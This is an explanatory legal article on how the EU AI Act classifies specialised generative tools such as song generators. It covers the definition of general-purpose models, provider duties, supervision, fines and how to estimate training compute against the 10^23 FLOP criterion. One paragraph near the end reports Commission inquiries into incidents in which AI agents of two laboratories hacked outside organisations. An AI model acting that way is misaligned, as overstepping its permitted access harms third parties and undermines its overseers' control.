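# Classifying specialised generative AI: music, image and text tools under the EU AI Act

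## Models, systems and the legal categories for generative AI

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, and are stricter for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks on which many different products can run. Generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images, audio or video, can come under both sets of rules. Which rules apply to a tool depends partly on facts that its users never see, such as whether the network behind a song-writing website can only write songs or can also draft contracts and write computer code.

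### The parts of a song generator

A music website might let a visitor type "a sad waltz about a lighthouse" and get back two minutes of music with vocals. The music comes from an AI model, in this case a neural network, which consists of an architecture (the plan by which numbers flow through it) and weights, or parameters (the numbers set by training). Developers add a text box and a play button to the model, along with user accounts, code that turns the typed request into a form the network accepts, and filters that block, for example, requests for a famous singer's voice. The model and these added components together make up an AI system.

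Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, such as songs. The Act has no matching definition of an AI model, but recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (European Parliament and Council, 2024). A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

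Filters are harder to assign to the model or the system than the interface is. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that bans systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, lists safeguards that a provider might use, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filtering. Data cleaning and refusal training change what the network has learned, so their effects remain when someone copies the weights. Guardrails and filters are usually separate software, and another company can leave them out when it builds its own product on the same model. Two song websites built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

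A laboratory might train the model, a start-up might build the website, and an advertising agency might use the website to make jingles. Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, for money or for free. The start-up is the provider of the system. The agency is a deployer, which Article 3(4) defines as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a parent who makes a birthday song at home is not a deployer.

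Article 3(3) defines providers only in relation to AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A laboratory that licenses out a song model on its own is therefore a provider under the Act only if the model is general-purpose. Otherwise, the start-up is the first company with a provider's duties. The definition also covers those who have a model developed for them, so a record label that pays the laboratory to train a model and then markets it as its own could be the provider instead. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, says in its answers to common questions that it must assess case by case under whose authority a model was trained, and that contracts between the parties are one factor.

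### Three ways to build a narrow tool

Training a generator means adjusting its weights until its predictions come close to real examples. Developers take a recording, hide part of it or bury it in noise, and have the network fill in what is missing. A program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody has to label the recordings, because the hidden part is the right answer. This method is called self-supervision, a term the Act uses. Developers usually also pair recordings with written descriptions, so that the network learns to connect the word "waltz" with music in three-four time.

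A model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data. A developer who trains a model from scratch on songs alone gets one that has learned melody, timbre and sung words but has not been trained on contracts or code. This is the simplest way to make a specialised generator, and the resulting limits are in the model's weights themselves.

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a general model built by someone else and continues its training on songs, which costs far less than training a new model. The result is better at songs but may well keep most of the original model's other abilities. How much it keeps depends on the length of the extra training and on which weights the developer allowed to change, so a fine-tuned network labelled a "music model" has to be tested to establish how narrow it is.

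A start-up can also offer a songwriting tool without training a model. It sends each visitor's request to a general model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, with a standing instruction to write songs and decline everything else. Only the software around the model is specialised. Under Article 3(68), such a start-up is a downstream provider, meaning a company that integrates an AI model, its own or another's, into an AI system.

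These three products can look identical to a user, but they differ in law because only the one whose model was trained from scratch on songs is likely to contain no general-purpose model. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and offers that system on the market, the model counts as being on the market too, even if the provider sells only the finished application. The duties for models apply in addition to the duties for systems. The exception is for models used purely in internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

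An application that calls a general-purpose AI model may itself be a general-purpose AI system. Article 3(66) reserves that term for a system based on such a model that "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. A website that can only produce songs does not meet this definition, even though its underlying model is general-purpose. But the definition depends on what the system can do, and a standing instruction to produce only songs does little to limit that. If visitors can easily get the website to write their tax letters, its provider will have trouble arguing that it serves one purpose.

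### Generative, foundation and general-purpose

People often treat "generative", "foundation" and "general-purpose" as synonyms, an easy mistake because all three terms fit the large language models behind well-known chatbots. A generative model produces new content. A foundation model is trained broadly and then reused in many products. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks well.

Many tools are generative without being general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only to increase the resolution of images. The model generates content in the ordinary sense, because it produces new pixels, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose if it can do nothing else. Few developers would want to build other kinds of products on it either.

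Other models serve as foundations without generating content. An encoder trained on a wide range of web text, for example, turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers adapt such encoders for search, spam filtering and sorting customer complaints.

A model could also be a foundation within a single field. For example, other companies might adapt a network trained on a large music catalogue to tag genres, separate vocals from instruments or write accompaniments. They would be reusing it like a foundation model, but only for musical tasks. Whether those tasks make up a "wide range" depends on how finely one divides them, and the Act has no rule for counting tasks.

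A model could also perform a wide range of tasks without generating content, at least in theory. An example would be a vision model that identifies plants, reads handwriting, counts cars and spots cracks in concrete, but outputs only labels and numbers. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, does not require a model to produce content. If the developers had trained this model on a fixed list of such tasks and nobody could adapt it to a new one, it would also be a poor example of a foundation model.

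### How the legislators arrived at the present categories

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had none of these categories. It regulated AI systems, mostly according to their intended uses, which left it unclear how to treat software with no single use. The Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states, was the first to address this. Its draft of May 2022 defined a general purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, translation, and audio and video generation.

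This idea of generality was very different from today's. A system needed only one ability, as long as it was useful in many places and the provider intended it to be used that way. Since audio generation was on the list, a song generator that other companies could build into games, films and greeting cards had a fair claim to be general-purpose. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022), a legal commentary on the Council's December 2022 position, likewise gives speech recognition software, which does one thing, as an example of the category.

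The practical effect on a song generator would probably have been small. The Council was worried about general software being built into high-risk products, such as image recognition used in live facial recognition. Its text left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to general systems, rather than applying them directly. The Commission would do this through an implementing act (secondary legislation) after an impact assessment.

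The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's compromise text on 18 November 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022). OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December without time to rethink it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes legislators as surprised by the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems in 2023.

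Parliament settled its position in June 2023, moving the focus from the product to the underlying model. It defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks (quoted in Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025, *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*). Parliament kept a separate definition of a general purpose AI system as one that could be used in a wide range of applications for which it was not specifically designed.

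Parliament's draft Article 28b set out duties for the new category. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI Foundation Models and Generative Purpose AI* (2023) explains that these duties applied whether a company supplied the model alone or inside a product. The recitals to Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, give its reasons and outline the duties. Providers were to assess and reduce risks, govern their training data and document the model for downstream companies. Providers of generative foundation models were also to disclose that an AI system had made the content.

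Recital 60g is the most interesting passage for specialised generators. In it, Parliament expressly excluded pre-trained models built for "a narrower, less general, more limited set of applications" that nobody can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Parliament reasoned that such models are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a network trained only on songs can have billions of parameters, and its narrow output does not make them easier to interpret. Because the generative duty applied to foundation models, the exclusion would also have exempted a narrow song model, even one that produced convincing fake vocals.

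By November 2023 Parliament and the Council had to merge Parliament's text about models with the Council's text about systems. In a note to the ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), the presidency observed that the two approaches addressed different parts of the supply chain but seemed to share the same concerns. Its compromise regulated models, as Parliament wanted, but used the Council's term "general-purpose" and dropped "foundation model" from the definitions.

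Three features of that compromise changed again before the end, and each bears on narrow tools:

- The November draft defined a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The words "displays significant generality" were not there. They were in the text published in January 2024, after the political agreement of December, so a provider can now point to a model's lack of generality as well as to its short list of tasks.
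- A general-purpose AI system could, in November, rest on any AI model. The final definition requires a general-purpose one.
- The draft put the duty to mark synthetic content on providers of general-purpose models. The final Act puts it on providers of the systems that generate the content, which brings in a song generator whatever model it uses.

The last of these changes largely explains how the present law is structured. Article 3 does not define generative AI. Whether the chapter on models applies depends on how broad a model's abilities are, while the rules aimed specifically at generative tools depend on what a system produces. The 2026 amendments, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), did not change this arrangement. Their only changes to Article 3 concerned the meaning of "safety component" and the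 definitions of smaller companies.

### Article 3(63) and recitals 97 to 99

Under the definition that emerged, a general-purpose AI model meets two central conditions: it has "significant generality", and it can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" with competence. It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, whether as a free download or through a paid API. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

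Article 3(63) also mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, but only after the word "including", so such training is neither required nor sufficient for a model to count as general-purpose. The model must also perform its tasks "competently", so a song model that can produce only a few lines of garbled speech has not gained a second task. However, the article does not list tasks, set a minimum number or provide a test of competence.

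Under EU law, recitals 97 to 99 can guide the reading of the Act's articles but cannot override them. Recital 97 separates models from systems and identifies generality and the range of tasks as the key characteristics of a general-purpose AI model. Recital 98 adds a measurable indicator: models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly produce many kinds of content, including text, audio, images and video.

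Read literally, recital 98 is too broad, because it sets no condition on what the training data contain. A song model with two billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on millions of recordings, fits its description, and recital 99 mentions audio. Yet the same model may only make songs, in which case it fails the condition in Article 3(63) that a general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A recital cannot remove that condition. I think the provider of such a model has the stronger argument that it is not general-purpose only if the facts about its abilities are clear.

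To give companies a test they can check, the Commission's guidelines combine the size test of recital 98 with the types of content in recital 99. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so a model that meets it but lacks generality is not a general-purpose AI model, while a smaller model that proves broadly capable is one. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

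## What the classification changes: duties, supervisors and dates

A company that trains a song model has to decide for itself whether the model is general-purpose, because no authority certifies this in advance. If it is, the company must meet the duties in Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission supervises its compliance. If it is not, the company's only duties under the Act are those that apply to its finished product.

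### What the provider of a general-purpose model owes

Most of the duties are in one short article. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with the 2026 amendments included, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request;
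- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing power and energy used, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Companies that build on the model get separate documents on its intended tasks, the provider's acceptable use rules, the formats it accepts and the origin of its training data. The provider must offer these without being asked, though it may protect trade secrets.

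The copyright policy mainly concerns an exception in Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. A record label might reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider needs a way to find and respect such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology.

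Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside the EU, by written mandate, before they put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Under Article 54(5), a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

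An open-source release removes some of these duties. Providers no longer have to prepare either set of documents, and those based outside the EU need no representative. Providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reasons that open models already provide transparency. Anyone can download and examine their architecture and weights, but nobody can work out from the weights which recordings a developer used in training.

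To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not monetise the model. A song model with downloadable weights but a licence that bans commercial use would probably not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the level in the Commission's indicative criterion. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic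 risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware from attack. Only general-purpose models can fall into this class, so a model that can only make songs stays outside it regardless of its training compute.

### Two song generators compared

Suppose a company in Lisbon and a company in Tallinn run song websites of equal quality. The Lisbon company trained one large model on text, speech and music. The model can hold a conversation and write code, although the website offers only songs. The Tallinn company trained its model only on songs, and its tests confirm that the model can do nothing else. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a music model like the Tallinn company's is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

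| | Lisbon: general-purpose model | Tallinn: song-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Article 53 | Required | Not required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Required | Left to contracts |
| Copyright policy under the AI Act | Required | Not required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Not required |
| EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
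| Marking of generated songs | Required | Required |
| Supervisor of the model | AI Office | None under the AI Act |
| Supervisor of the website | AI Office | National authority |

The copyright policy and the training summary matter most to people outside the two companies. A songwriter who suspects that the Lisbon company trained on her albums can start by reading its summary, which should describe the kinds of sources the company used but need not list every recording. The AI Office can fine the company for not publishing one. The Tallinn company does not have to tell her what kinds of sources it used. It must still comply with copyright law, including any reservation of rights she has made, but she would probably have to gather the evidence herself and go to court.

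This difference is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation of the copyright duties, which is that developers often train general-purpose models on vast amounts of material, some of it protected. The Tallinn company may have trained its model on millions of protected recordings, and the number of tasks a model can perform is a poor guide to how much protected work went into it. The distinction between general-purpose and specialised models makes more sense for the documentation duties. A company that builds a tax assistant on someone else's general model cannot easily foresee where the model will fail, whereas a buyer of a song model has a fairly good idea of what it does.

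Even so, Article 53 gives a start-up that licenses the Tallinn model no right to technical details from the Tallinn company. The start-up may need those details to carry out its own duties as the provider of a system, such as marking the songs, so it has to secure them by contract. It also cannot use the complaints procedure described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is only for companies that build on general-purpose models.

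### Who supervises

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

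The AI Office also supervises some systems under Article 75. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote that article. The European Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus in July 2026 to amend many parts of the AI Act. It also delayed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that make certain intimate images. It did not amend Articles 53 to 55 or the article on fines for model providers, so the Lisbon company's duties as a model provider have not changed.

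Under the new text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking (usually a corporate group), developed both. Recital 31, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists coherence and clarity among the reasons for the change. The wording also prevents a group from choosing its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the website in another.

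National authorities still supervise some systems of this type, including those used in critical infrastructure and those related to products covered by EU safety legislation. Few music tools fall under these exceptions, though a toy that composes songs might.

Under Article 75, the AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. If a designated video platform built the Tallinn model into its app, the AI Office would supervise the resulting system, even though the model is not general-purpose.

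If a start-up instead calls another company's general model through an API, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the start-up's website. Deployers mostly stay under national supervision too, so an advertising agency that makes jingles on the Lisbon website does not come under the AI Office merely because the website does.

A disagreement about classification can therefore also be about who may investigate. If the Lisbon company insisted that its model was not general-purpose, it would in effect be arguing that a national authority should supervise its website. An authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, allows the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and question staff for the systems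 it supervises.

The AI Office may not have the staff to use these powers widely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, cites a Pour Demain report that found the projected staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number. With limited staff, the AI Office will probably examine the most advanced models before song generators.

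### Dates, fines and enforcement so far

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles. If the Lisbon company launched its model in June 2025, it can therefore wait until 2027 to publish a training summary, whereas a September 2025 launch would have required the summary from the start.

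The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026. The duty to mark generated content began on the same day, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that considers its model narrow has good reason to keep dated records of how it tested the model's breadth. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading information or for refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate.

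The Tallinn company can still face fines over its website. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives maximums of €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. Smaller companies have gentler rules. The Omnibus added one for small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the EU definition of small and medium-sized businesses. Their maximum is the lower of the two figures for breaches outside the prohibited practices.

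Article 101 has no such rule. If the Lisbon company were a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, it could be fined at most €3 million for failing to mark its songs but up to €15 million for failing to publish a training summary. The Commission must take proportionality into account, so a fine near the maximum is unlikely for a company of that size.

As well as fining a provider, the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a start-up, this may be worse than a fine, because it could shut down every product that depends on the model. The Commission says that, for the most advanced models, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with providers how they are meeting the rules. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

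Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

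The legal question in these cases is whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during a laboratory's own tests. No one seriously disputes that the two companies' main models are general-purpose. The provider of a song model would therefore learn little about how the AI Office judges a model's breadth, even from a final decision.

### The order of questions

A developer or regulator can classify a specialised generator by working through five questions in order, since some answers make later questions unnecessary.

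1. Who supplies the model, and who supplies the system? A start-up that uses another company's model unchanged can go straight to the duties on systems. The rest of the classification is the model provider's problem.
2. How much compute did the training take, and what can the model produce? The answers show whether the model meets the Commission's indicative criterion.
3. How wide a range of tasks can the model perform competently? The answer can override the criterion in either direction, so the Tallinn company's model is not general-purpose even if it meets the criterion.
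4. Has anyone modified the model? A company that makes a large enough change to someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself, though its duties cover only the change.
5. What duties come with the system? Every provider of a generator has to answer this one, whatever the model underneath.

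## Estimating training compute and checking the modality

A model meets the European Commission's indicative criterion if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

The Commission published this test on 18 July 2025 and can amend or withdraw it if technology, the market or a court ruling makes a change necessary. It does not seem to have done so. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the original version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update dated 30 July, gives the threshold as "currently" 10^23. It also dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but these look like mistakes because the text it describes is the 2025 version.

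### Why these kinds of content

The Commission put language on the list because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of content gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Text-to-image and text-to-video models usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included them because flexible visual output can serve many tasks.

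"Text" includes computer code, and "audio" includes speech. Music is not on the list, so a purely instrumental generator does not meet the criterion even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A generator that sings meets the modality part of the criterion because the Commission treats sung lyrics as speech. Adding vocals to an instrumental model can therefore bring it within the criterion, even if the model does not improve at conversation. Mayer Brown's summary of the list, "language/images/audio", is too broad because it would include instrumental music.

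The Commission's criterion requires text-to-image generation, but one of its examples treats a model that only increases the resolution of photographs as meeting it, because the model "can generate images". The example is probably left over from the April 2025 draft, in which any image generation was enough. Under the final wording, an upscaler that takes no text prompt does not meet the modality half of the criterion.

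### Which operations count

For a model without systemic risk, training compute means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This covers the operations that produce the network's predictions during training and those that correct its weights. The systemic risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a wider total, called cumulative training compute, which can include the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

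*Muse* (2026), a paper on an open song generator, shows how the two thresholds count compute differently. The generator's developers had a GPT model write lyrics and style descriptions, fed these to the commercial song generator Suno, and trained their own model on the resulting songs. Generating the songs with Suno updated no weights in the new model, so that compute does not count towards 10^23. It could count towards 10^25, including the compute for any songs the developers discarded. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data is excluded, and according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the Muse developers released their training set.

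Even the wider total leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a method in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not say how to treat reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and the developer updates its weights according to how good they were. A provider could count the compute used to generate those outputs, on the grounds that it contributes directly to the updates, or count only the compute used for the updates. A cautious provider would include both.

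### Counting from hardware records

A developer who knows how long the chips ran can use this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

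U is well below 100% in practice, because chips wait for data and for one another. It is easy to confuse with the percentage shown in a chip's monitoring software, which is often the share of time the chip was busy. A chip can be busy all the time and still do only half the arithmetic it is capable of.

The Commission works through the case of an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developers reported 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, which gives N × L directly: 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 TFLOP/s (300 trillion operations a second) and a utilisation of 50%:

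7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The model is just above the threshold, but the 50% is an assumption. At 40%, the result falls below the threshold, to 0.86 × 10^23. The model reaches the threshold at about 46%. In the April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office assumed 56% and got 1.2 × 10^23 for the same model.

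Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For the image model, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.40 × 10^23, so an acceptable estimate may not settle whether the model meets the criterion. Providers must still report their best estimate rather than the lowest figure in the range, and the Commission expects them to record its assumptions and uncertainties in writing. The draft was much stricter, automatically accepting approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

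### Counting from parameters and data

Without hardware records, a developer can often estimate compute from the design of the model. For large language models built as dense transformers, the Commission gives a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the small units, such as pieces of words, into which developers divide the data. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and it is dense if it uses every parameter to process every token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations.

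The Commission applied the shortcut to several language models, which it does not name. Four of them show how far compute and size can diverge:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The largest model here, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute to train and is the only one below the compute threshold. A test based only on recital 98's figure of one billion parameters would include it and exclude the 600-million-parameter model. The compute threshold does the opposite, because the smaller model's developers trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

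D counts every token that the network processes, including repeats. The developers of the 2.6-billion-parameter model had only 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, so D is 10 trillion. This matters for music developers, who are likely to reuse recordings because they are scarcer than web text.

### A song generator worked through

*YuE* (2025) describes an open-weight model that turns lyrics into full songs. In its developers' blind comparisons in early 2025, listeners rated it about level with the commercial services Udio and Tiangong, and behind Suno's version 4. The paper gives enough figures to estimate the model's training compute.

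A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, so the developers first had to convert sound into tokens. They used a ready-made codec, a network that compresses audio. It divides a recording into 50 slices a second and replaces each slice with the number of the closest match in a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 entries. One match per slice preserves the melody and the words but loses detail, so further codebooks encode detail that the earlier ones left out. YuE uses eight codebooks, so a three-minute track becomes 9,000 tokens in the first and 72,000 in total.

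YuE uses two networks. The first has 7 billion parameters and generates the song as first-codebook tokens, with separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment. The second has 1 billion parameters and fills in the detail. The larger network was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then 750 billion more with longer sequences, and finally 40 billion from the best recordings, for a total of 1.79 trillion. The smaller network was trained on 2 trillion.

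- Larger network: 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.79 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP
- Smaller network: 6 × 1 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is about 8.7 × 10^22, slightly below the threshold. Adding the two networks' compute assumes that they form one model, which seems right because neither can make a finished song alone, though the Commission does not discuss the point. The larger network was trained on only about 240 billion distinct tokens, each used roughly seven times on average. Using the number of distinct tokens for D would therefore give about a seventh of that network's actual compute.

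The shortcut also leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it. This compute grows with the length of the sequence. The Commission says the omission is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the sequence. Almost any model meets that condition. YuE's longest training sequences had 16,384 tokens, so its number of parameters only has to be much larger than 1,365. The Commission seems to have misstated the condition. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom it cites, compare the network's width, not its number of parameters, with a twelfth of the sequence length. Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and it is typically in the thousands.

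YuE's developers followed the design of LLaMA 2, a family of language models whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If YuE's larger network has the same dimensions, attention adds about 15% to its compute for the first trillion tokens and about 31% after that, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP in all. This raises YuE's total to about 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 threshold. The estimates with and without attention are both within the permitted margin of error, so neither establishes whether YuE exceeds the threshold.

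The shortcut may not work for other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so using the full parameter count gives too high a figure. To correct for this, the AI Office's draft defined P as the parameters active at each step, but the final guidelines limit the formula to dense models. Many music generators also do not predict tokens one by one. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes DiffRhythm, which represents a song as continuous numbers and refines the whole song at every step, so there is no obvious token count to use for D.

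*ACE-Step 1.5* (Song and Zhao, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model plans the song, and a diffusion transformer produces the audio by turning noise into sound in steps. No single P and D describe the whole system, so its developer can use the hardware formula or, for each part, multiply the operations in one full training pass by the number of passes. ACE-Step 1.5 can run with less than 4 GB of graphics memory, but this isn't evidence that it took little compute to train, as the Commission's 600-million-parameter example shows.

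### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office was trying to quantify the "large amount of data" in recital 98, and compute combines data and model size in one figure. To find a typical value, the AI Office looked at four models with roughly a billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a small language model to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an image generator.

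The final guidelines drop the two models with the least compute and add six language models, all above 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that non-commercial groups had trained several of the draft's examples purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. By the 6PD shortcut, the change raises a "large amount of data" for a billion-parameter model from about 1.7 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion.

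The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A research group that publishes a general-purpose model can also be a provider, even if it charges nothing. The new examples also reflect how commercial developers tend to train small models on enormous amounts of text to make them cheaper to run. If that practice changed, the typical figure would change too.

The higher threshold made song generators less likely to be classified as general-purpose, but another change had the opposite effect. The draft presumed that a model was general-purpose only if it could generate text or images, so a model trained only on speech fell outside the presumption even at 10^23 FLOP. The final version counts speech as language, and so covers singing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, also notes that the draft made the threshold a rebuttable presumption. The final text calls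 it an indicative criterion, which sounds less like a formal burden of proof.

### Is compute a fair measure of breadth?

One objection to the compute criterion is that a developer can use a lot of compute to train a model for a single task. Doubling the training time of a model trained only on piano recordings does not make it more general. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and treats the criterion as only indicative.

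The argument for using training compute is practical, since many companies have to classify their own models and most can estimate compute from records they already have. The Commission considers a complete list of general-purpose tasks unworkable. In the draft, the AI Office judged benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, "still too immature" to classify models reliably, but the Commission says it may take them into account in future.

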